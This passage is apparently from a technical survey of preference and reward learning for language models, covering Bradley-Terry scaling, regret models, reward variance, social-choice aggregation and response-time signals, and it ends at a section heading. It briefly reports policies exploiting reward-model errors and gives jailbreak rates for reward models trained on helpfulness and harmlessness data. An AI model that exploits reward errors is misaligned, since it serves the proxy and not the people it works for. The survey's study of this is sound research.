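Developers can correct a factor shared by all prompts by trying several values of β, but this does not correct a factor that differs between prompts. If judges are twice as consistent about medicine as about poetry, an improvement of the same size will look twice as large on a medical prompt as on a poetry prompt, and training will change the medical answers more.

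#### Transforming the scores on purpose

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that Bradley-Terry scores are often the wrong ones to maximise. Suppose one response beats a good reference response 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent. Their scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten, although a person might hardly notice the difference between them.

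They propose a different aim, which is to make each response more likely in proportion to the probability that it is good, where "good" means that people would prefer it to the reference response. The formula for the penalised policy then requires the developer to maximise the logarithm of that probability,

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where σ is the logistic curve and r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. Subtracting r_ref(x) removes the unknown constant for each prompt, which would otherwise affect the result because the transformation is not linear. With these scores, the response with the 99.9 per cent win rate gains only about 1 per cent relative to the other.

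The transformation also matters when a developer adds the scores from two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In another of their examples, one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each quality, while another wins 45 per cent of the time on one quality and 99 per cent on the other. Their Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum. But if the two judgements are independent, the first response beats the reference on both qualities with probability 81 per cent, and the second with probability 45 per cent. Ranking the responses on each quality would not be enough to determine which is better overall.

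Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to AI judges, the transformed rewards led to more wins at a given distance from the reference policy. Since the transformation preserves the order of the responses to each prompt, all the improvement came from changing the gaps between their rewards. The new gaps followed from the aim the researchers chose, not from additional data about people's preferences.

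Developers can also train a policy that doesn't depend on the unknown gaps between scores. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with the response's percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves these percentiles the same, so the reward affects the policy only through its order. But the gaps between percentiles depend on how common the responses are. If A, B and C are equally common, their percentiles are evenly spaced, even if A contains a fatal error and B differs from C only in a comma.

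### Rewards for outcomes and for decisions

When actions have random results, error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to identify the better action, even without a penalty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 0. The risky action earns −10 half the time and a prize the other half. If the prize is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is better. If the prize is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person comparing outcomes prefers the prize to 0 and 0 to −10, so the comparisons cannot show which action to take.

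Noise would solve the problem in theory. Under the logistic link, a person would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. The learner would need tens of thousands of answers to the same question to tell these rates apart.

The most common model of such comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards in each segment and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues show that this model can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a reward of −2 or take two steps to the exit. People compare single steps, and they prefer either step to quitting, whether the reward for each step is −0.5 or −1.5. But the two steps total −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so the agent should quit only in the second case.

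Even noisy comparisons cannot identify a constant added to the reward at every step if the segments compared are always the same length, and that constant can change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both segments' totals equally, so no choice probability changes. But the agent now gains a point for each step and does best by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues' theorem for noisy comparisons of segments avoids this problem because it allows the segments to differ in length. Knox and colleagues found that learning from equal-length segments failed catastrophically in tasks of this kind unless they corrected for the unknown constant.

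#### The regret model

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a segment are, instead of adding up the rewards. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring a segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own.

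If people compare by regret, error-free comparisons are enough to identify the optimal policies. The highest-ranked segments are exactly those with zero regret, so they show which actions are optimal in each state. In the prize example, the comparisons now differ between the two prize values. Someone who knows the prize is worth 11 prefers the risky action even after seeing it lose, while someone who knows it is worth 9 prefers the safe action even to a win.

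The drawback is that the judge must already have weighed the prize against the loss, because outcomes alone do not show whether the risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour. It is also unclear whether people naturally approve of a sound bet that loses, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question can influence this. The theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies are the same, so it does not provide the gaps needed for training with a penalty.

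To test the model, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare short routes taken by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface and any coin or roadblock. The workers first learned these values and practised driving the van. After removing those who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

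The regret model predicted these preferences better than the model based on summed rewards. Its average cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for predicting 50/50 every time. For a given difference in summed rewards, people tended to favour the route that left the van in a better position.

The researchers then trained policies on subsets of the data. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

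These results show that people consider where a route leads as well as what it has cost so far. The van always moved as directed, so the experiment did not test whether people ignore luck, which is where the regret model differs most from a model based on outcomes.

### Choosing between models

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem, which the medical and poetry examples illustrated earlier, is a case where ordinal data fail the test. The data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and the use is to select the developer's most preferred model from a feasible set. The theorem has the following premises:

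- The numbers of prompts and responses are finite, and the preferences belong to a single developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people.
- The developer's preferences over models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
- Each comparison records, without error, which of two responses to one prompt the developer prefers.
- The algorithm must select the best model for every such preference and every feasible set.

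Because of the last premise, the theorem does not apply to an algorithm that knows something about the developer's priorities in advance, for example that medical accuracy always comes before style. It also requires feasible sets in which no model is best on every prompt.

Real training seems to involve trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The total loss fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it started. A higher loss on an example does not always mean a worse answer, but it does mean that training improved the fit to some preferences while worsening the fit to others.

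#### Can choice frequencies supply the trade-offs?

One could object that real comparisons contain errors, and that the error rates reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward. If so, the theorem's third premise excludes the information that RLHF relies on.

The objection is formally correct. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same amount of noise on every prompt, unlimited comparisons leave only a positive factor shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt undetermined. Neither affects which model is best, so the comparisons are enough to identify it.

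If noise differs between prompts, choice frequencies identify only the reward gap between two responses divided by the noise on their prompt. A reward estimated by assuming equal noise may therefore favour the wrong model, and this error cannot be detected from comparisons within prompts.

Differences in noise between prompts matter more when the win rates are closer. Suppose a correction to a medical answer wins 95 per cent of the time and a change to a poem wins 60 per cent. The log odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so the medical correction is the larger improvement unless judgements about the poem are more than seven times as noisy. In Xing's reanalysis of the experiment with angled bars, noise varied by a factor of six between people, so a factor of seven between prompts would be large but not absurd. If the two changes instead win 95 and 99 per cent of the time, their order reverses if judgements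 about the first are 60 per cent noisier than judgements about the second.

Choice frequencies can therefore help a developer choose between models when one improvement wins far more reliably than the other. They are least helpful when both improvements are obvious, as with the spelling mistake and the overdose. To address this, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for each improvement.

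### Pairwise accuracy and training

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. This measure depends only on the order of the scores. If the gaps between scores also affect training, two reward models with the same accuracy should produce different policies, and researchers have tested this.

Razin and colleagues focus on reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses drawn from the current policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and very low variance if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

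Low variance slows training. In policy-gradient methods, the standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, the policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own responses, so it changes little when those differences are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

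They also prove that, for any starting policy, some reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that orders almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model need not order more than 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. It gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, so the policy moves quickly towards that response. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

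The experiment tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Another reward was a compressed version of ArmoRM, with smaller gaps between scores but the same order. Others came from reward models trained on ArmoRM's comparisons, some involving the policy's own responses and others involving responses from UltraFeedback. The table shows five of the seven rewards, all adjusted to a common overall scale.

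| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from both, in equal parts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward did. After the first pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. These correlations are negative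 partly because the experiment included a reward designed to be accurate and slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is usually harmful.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors. More accurate rewards also tended to produce policies that reached the same true reward while staying closer to the starting point. Accuracy is therefore more valuable to a developer who can train for a long time or who wants to change the model as little as possible.

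Multiplying all the scores by a large number does not easily fix low variance, because in practice the algorithm estimates its updates from a sample of responses, and multiplication increases the noise in those estimates along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the scores did not change the results.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. When the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared accuracy on its own benchmark with the results of training and found something similar. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, but even a top-scoring reward model often failed to improve the policy if the two had started from different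 base models.

#### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a reward with the wrong order can sometimes train a policy faster than the true reward. In their simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable weight, which changes at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Training therefore favours responses that are already common, as long as they are better than average.

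For example, suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's weight rises about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's, so the policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. The average reward then approaches 0.8, and progress almost stops because the excellent response is so rare. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the excellent response is better than average, and the policy moves towards it from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent response is rare enough at first.

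Under the same formula, the gaps between the scores of responses A, B and C can determine whether training first raises or lowers B's weight. If the policy starts by giving each response a third of the time, the average score is 1.17 when B scores 1.5 and 0.83 when B scores 0.5. The first step of training therefore increases B's weight when B scores 1.5 and reduces it when B scores 0.5, although the order of the responses is the same.

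Developers face a similar choice when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. With other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked as well or better, so the best score for a half-correct answer depends on what the model can already do.

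These results suggest that some ordering mistakes should count less when developers evaluate a reward model. Shang and colleagues propose a measure that ignores a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to favour that response. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the new measure with ordinary accuracy. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve the policy most. However, its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4, and some of the correlations they measured were negative.

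*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark, which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, tracks the results of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning more closely than other benchmarks do. Training results also depend on the policy, so a developer choosing between reward models still has good reason to try them in short training runs on the policy they plan to use.

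## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 57 per cent means a narrow preference. But a group of people who all have strong preferences can produce the same rate if they disagree.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 3 units, the other 40 per cent prefer B by 10, and everyone chooses according to the logistic link. A's supporters choose A 95 per cent of the time and B's supporters almost never do, so about 57 per cent of all choices go to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by 0.29, a gap that no one in the population has. But B has the higher average utility, since the mean difference between A and B is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2.

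The pooled rate mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people, so it no longer measures anyone's strength of preference. B's supporters already choose B nearly every time, so doubling their gap would leave the rate at 57 per cent.

Asking the same people twice would separate lasting disagreement from individual uncertainty. In this example, two different people disagree 49 per cent of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only 5 per cent of the time. If everyone were equally unsure and chose A with probability 0.57, both figures would be 49 per cent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. They also point out that an even split can come from people who think the answers are equally good but have to pick one, and that letting people abstain would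 show how many there are. Their proof assumes that people answer afresh the second time, which is doubtful if they remember their first answer.

### Units shared between people

The figure of −2.2 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for A's supporters as for B's. Choices cannot confirm this, because a gap of 10 may reflect a strong preference or consistent choosing. If B's supporters are more than 2.2 times as consistent as A's at the same strength of preference, A has the higher average utility instead. Xing found sixfold differences in consistency between people.

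A more radical objection is that no observation can show that one person's preference is stronger than another's, which would make an average of utilities meaningless. But people often make such comparisons from evidence other than choices. Few would doubt that a student who cannot afford university has more at stake in learning about a grant than a rich student has in skipping a paragraph about it. Theorists who study average utility generally assume that utilities can be compared between people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), for example, assumes that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same amount of noise.

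### Hidden context and the Borda count

The grant example comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour those answers. The customer's income is hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context also includes the instructions a judge received and random errors of judgement.

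Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks items by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. With n items, the Borda count of item a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of choices that go to a over b, and p(a, a) is ½. It is a's average win rate against all items. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for each item.

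Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If the fitted scores û predicted too low an average win rate for a, raising û(a) would improve the fit, and if they predicted too high a rate, lowering it would. At the best fit, the predicted and actual averages are therefore equal:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)),

where σ is the logistic curve. With the other scores in place, the right-hand side is a strictly increasing function of û(a), and it is the same function for every item. One item therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

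The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two items, but with more it can depend on which other items are in the data. Suppose people make no mistakes when they compare three answers, A, B and C, where C is a copy of B with a typo. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of the time against each of the others. B wins 40 per cent of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is higher. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, about 0.3 for B and about −1.2 for C, although most people prefer A to B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours.

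The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first.

#### Borda count and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank items by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, with a mild condition on its shape. The distribution is not the same for every item in the grant example, because opinions differ far more about answers that mention grants than about other answers.

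In general, no algorithm can recover even the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons. If people make no mistakes, changing the utility gap for B's supporters from 10 to 1 leaves every choice the same, but A's average utility is now 1.4 higher than B's.

When people choose without error, an item's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. A percentile cannot exceed 100, which limits the influence of extreme preferences. This limit hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that favored whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

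#### Learning a distribution of scores

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, using the same normal formula whose scale Fang and colleagues later fixed with anchors. The other fits a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may affect the answer's utility.

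In a simulation, a hidden coin toss changed the utility of some items but not others. The standard method's scores followed the Borda count rather than average utility, while the new method gave the affected items high variances.

The researchers also used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some judges were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models without data on which instruction each judge had received, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

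| Training data | Method | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Separate probabilities, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its utility distribution, which lowers the score of answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. The caution was necessary, because ranking answers by their average utility under the new method gave jailbreak rates of 30.5 and 32.1 per cent, both higher than the standard method's.

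These tests measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The method also treats one person's utilities for two answers as unrelated, although someone who likes one blunt answer will probably like another.

### More answers from each person

Recovering average utility remains a problem even if people's errors follow a known link. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses their preferred option with probability σ(5 × gap). If ten people prefer A by 0.1 and two prefer B by 1, B's supporters gain twice as much in total as A's, yet A gets 52 per cent of choices. A would get the same share if all twelve people preferred it by 0.016. If each person answers once, no method can tell the two groups apart. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for every link except a straight line, for which the average choice would depend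 only on the average gap.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility this can lose. They divide the average utility of the best policy by that of the policy a method chooses, and call this ratio distortion. For any method, there is some population for which the ratio is at least about β/2, where β is the number that multiplies the gap, 5 in this example.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, by Aiyer and Shao (2026), studies the case where each person compares answers from the same two language models d times. Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time. The probability of any sequence of d answers is then a polynomial in p of degree d, such as p²(1 − p) for two choices of A followed by one of B. Unlimited data therefore determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. The person's utility gap is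 log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial, so two populations can match on all d averages and still have average gaps of opposite sign.

Such gaps shrink exponentially as d grows, because polynomials of higher degree approximate the logarithm better. If the closest two models differ by Δ in average utility, the number of repeats needed is of order log(1/Δ). One method that achieves this uses the series

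log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …,

where q = 1 − p. Since pᵏ is the chance that a person's first k answers all favour A, the learner can estimate each term without knowing p. Someone who answers A, A, A, B contributes 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83. By contrast, the obvious method of estimating each person's gap, capping it at the largest possible value and averaging the results can need order 1/Δ² repeats, because the cap biases the estimates.

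Aiyer and Shao also propose a randomised version that asks most people only a few times and gives extra weight to long runs of the same answer. In one set of simulations, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person, although a few people had to answer many times.

The number of repeats needed also depends heavily on the size of the gaps. In the opening example, where B's supporters prefer B by 10 units, the series needs about 50 terms before its average favours B. Existing datasets have far fewer repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and repeats of the same comparison were presumably much rarer. Real repeats might also help less than the theory suggests, because the theory requires independent answers. Aiyer and Shao simulated the repeats in their experiments, including those based on Arena votes.

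Assumptions about how people differ can reduce the data needed. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, if each person's reward is a linear function of known features, two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions to identify how preferences are distributed across the population.

### Choices among three items

A developer may also want to know which preferences go together, to help predict a person's next choice from their past ones. Pairwise comparisons sometimes give no information about this. For example, if people's utilities for answers A, B and C are jointly normal with the same mean, each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, whatever the correlations between the utilities.

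Choices among all three answers are more informative. If the utilities are independent and equally spread, each answer is the favourite of a third of people. If A and B are near-copies, so that anyone who likes one likes the other, about half of people prefer C and the rest are split between A and B.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise comparisons never identify the means and correlations of three or more normally distributed utilities, while best-of-three choices always do. Best-of-three choices still can't determine the single unit of utility for the whole population or any amount that a person adds to all of their own utilities.

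The proof starts with three items. The share of people who rank them A, B, C equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share whose favourite is B, so best-of-three choices and pairs together give the frequency of all six rankings. Only differences between utilities affect choices, so each person can be represented as a point on a plane, which three lines through the origin divide into six wedges, one for each ranking. The pair frequencies give the distance from the centre of the distribution to each line, measured in standard deviations. Once the distribution is rescaled to be circular, the share of people in each wedge determines the angles between the lines, which give the correlations. With more than three items, triples that share a pair put all the estimates on the same scale.

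This result is consistent with the theorem that pooled comparisons cannot determine average utility, because assuming a normal distribution supplies the missing information. The normal distribution is symmetric, so for any two items, most people prefer the one with the higher average utility. The two opposed groups in the opening example violate this assumption.

With n items, the number of three-way rankings needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as n², which is close to the best possible rate. However, the guarantee for small samples is weak because it contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the frequency of the rarest ranking of any three items. This factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸ even if all six rankings are equally common.

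### Experts of differing reliability

Some disagreement is simply error. If all judges are trying to report the same reward, the learner can estimate how reliable each one is. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, expert k prefers item i to item j with probability

σ(αₖ(R(i) − R(j))),

where R is the shared reward and αₖ is the expert's trust value. A large positive value means a reliable expert, zero means one who answers at random, and a negative value means one who tends to choose the worse item.

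Hosseini and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities identify R up to an affine transformation if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other and a chain of shared pairs with unequal rewards links the experts. Under these conditions, the choice probabilities also identify the relative trust values. Because everyone shares the same reward, differences in consistency can only be differences in noise, so there is no need to compare units between people.

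Unlike the affine transformations discussed so far, this transformation can have a negative multiplier. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data cannot identify which end of the ranking is the top. TriTrust-PBRL resolves this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber contrary ones. In simulations with ten experts, it found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time when this was true, and the wrong one when contrary experts were in the majority. The rewards also had to start at or near zero. With three reliable experts and one contrary one, the method was right in all 200 runs that started from zero, but in only 36 per cent of those that started from large random rewards.

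In four simulated robot tasks, the method also did better than weighting all experts equally. It assumes that everyone shares the same reward, which is reasonable in those tasks but would be harmful if people wanted different things. In the opening example, the model would give B's supporters a negative trust value and count their choices of B as evidence for A.

### Aims other than average utility

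A developer might not want to maximise average utility. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first. Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, so in a group of two it is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that maximising Nash welfare also requires more than one comparison per person, because with only one each, an indifferent population looks the same as a sharply divided one.

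Some aims from voting theory need only ordinal data. The table below applies four aims to the example with the misspelled copy, where A's supporters prefer A to B by 3, B's supporters prefer B to A by 10, and C is slightly worse than B for everyone.

| Aim | Sufficient data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Everyone's strength of preference, in shared units | B |
| Highest Borda count | Share of people who prefer each answer, for every pair | B |
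| Most majority wins (Copeland's rule) | Which answer the majority prefers, for every pair | A |
| Maximal lottery | Size of the majority, for every pair | A |

A maximal lottery is a policy that gives each answer with a set probability, chosen so that no other policy's answers would beat its answers on average. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always gives that answer. If majorities form a cycle, it mixes several answers. The training method Nash learning from human feedback looks for such a policy without first fitting a reward.

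Standard reward learning can fail to meet even modest ordinal requirements. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires a method to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the reward function can produce such a ranking. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each answer meets the first requirement but not the second, as the misspelled copy shows. If the reward is a linear function of the answers' features, the model can fail both. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and a unanimous preference between two similar answers may have little influence on them, so the weights that best fit the other comparisons can reverse that preference.

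Ge and colleagues propose a version of Copeland's rule that meets both requirements. They prove that no linear method based on majorities alone can guarantee Pareto optimality, so their rule must also use information about where people are unanimous.

Even a developer who wants high average utility has a reason to consider Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about β/2 for large β, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when the policy is unconstrained, and it grows exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to a reference model. These results are for the least favourable populations, and the difference could be much smaller for a typical one.

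None of the ordinal aims helps the low-income students, however. If 80 per cent of customers slightly prefer an answer that leaves out the grants, it beats the answer that mentions them, whether the developer uses majority vote, Borda count or the maximal lottery. A developer who thinks the students' need should outweigh the other customers' mild annoyance has to find out how strong both preferences are.

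## Measuring strength of preference alongside the choice

To learn how strong people's preferences are, a developer can collect more information with each choice. People can say whether the answer they chose is slightly or much better, or name the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. A program can also record how long they took to choose. Each signal can supply part of the missing scale but relies on a different assumption.

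| Signal | Scale it can fix | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Gaps between scores, relative to the noise in a person's judgement | Decisions get faster in a known way as the gap grows |
| Stated strength | Gaps, in units the developer chooses | The developer knows how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" are |
| Willingness to pay | Gaps in dollars, for all prompts | An extra dollar is always worth the same |

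### The drift-diffusion model

People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes this as a gradual build-up of evidence. After time t, the evidence in favour of the first item is

E(t) = μt + B(t),

where μ is the gap between the two items' scores and B(t) is random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person chooses the first item if the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and the second if it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher barrier.

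Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

P(first item) = 1/(1 + e^(−2aμ)) and average time = a·tanh(aμ)/μ.

The choices therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model, with 2aμ as the gap. The following table applies the formulas with a = 1.

| Gap μ | First item wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
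| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful for large gaps. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 reduces mistakes from one in 56 to one in 3,000, a change that would take thousands of answers to measure. But it also halves the decision time, which a few dozen answers could reveal.

If we count a choice of the first item as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(aμ). Dividing this average by the average time gives μ/a. For one person with a fixed barrier, this ratio identifies all the gaps up to a single positive factor.

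Response times can also separate caution from strength of preference. Suppose two judges perceive the same gap of 0.5, but one has a barrier of 1 and the other 2. The cautious judge picks the better item 88.1 per cent of the time instead of 73.1 per cent, so the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is twice as large. The cautious judge also takes 3.3 times as long, which halves the ratio of choice to time. Multiplying the two estimates gives 2aμ × μ/a = 2μ², which doesn't depend on the barrier. However, differences in speed still distort the estimates. If one judge thinks twice as fast as another and is just as accurate, this method estimates gaps 41 per cent larger for the faster judge.

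#### People with different preferences

Decision times can help when people disagree. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people preferred answer A by 3 units and 40 per cent preferred B by 10. If everyone has a barrier of 1, A's supporters take 0.60 units of time on average to choose and B's supporters take 0.20. The vote shares alone suggest a narrow preference for A, but the difference in times indicates that B's supporters have stronger preferences.

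The learner still has to model the differences between people. Dividing the population's average choice by its average response time gives 0.32 in favour of A, although B has the higher average utility. This ratio weights people by how long they take, so it gives the most weight to those who care least. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead gives each person a separate drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must infer a new type of person's rewards from a few examples. The paper proves that choices alone are not enough to do this for every type of person, and that adding response times removes this limitation if the drift-diffusion model is correct.

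### Response times without a noise model

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that a condition on response times can reveal which of two items a person prefers, even if we know neither the distribution of the noise nor exactly how the strength of preference affects speed.

Let v be how much better A seems than B at the moment of choice. The person chooses A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and answers faster when v is further from zero. The condition is that, for every time limit, the person chooses A within the limit at least as often as they choose B within it.

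The answers within a given time limit are those where v is above some value c or below −c. The condition therefore means that P(v ≥ c) is at least P(v ≤ −c) for every c. The average of v is the integral of the difference between these two probabilities over all positive c, so it cannot be negative. A's average utility is therefore at least as high as B's.

A majority of choices would not establish this, because the person might choose B less often but by a larger margin. The choices of B would then be the fastest, and the condition would fail.

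The theorem gives only the order of two items. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between items that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats C in 80 per cent of answers, so v is below zero in the other 20 per cent. Because the noise is symmetric, v is also at least twice its average in 20 per cent of answers. These are the fastest choices of A, and the slowest of them gives the person's response time when v is exactly twice its average. If B also usually beats C, but the corresponding time is longer, then the average v must be larger for A over C than for B over C, so the person prefers A to B.

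If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can help predict choice probabilities for new pairs. Standard drift-diffusion models always meet the condition for two items, but real data may not.

### Learning from recorded times

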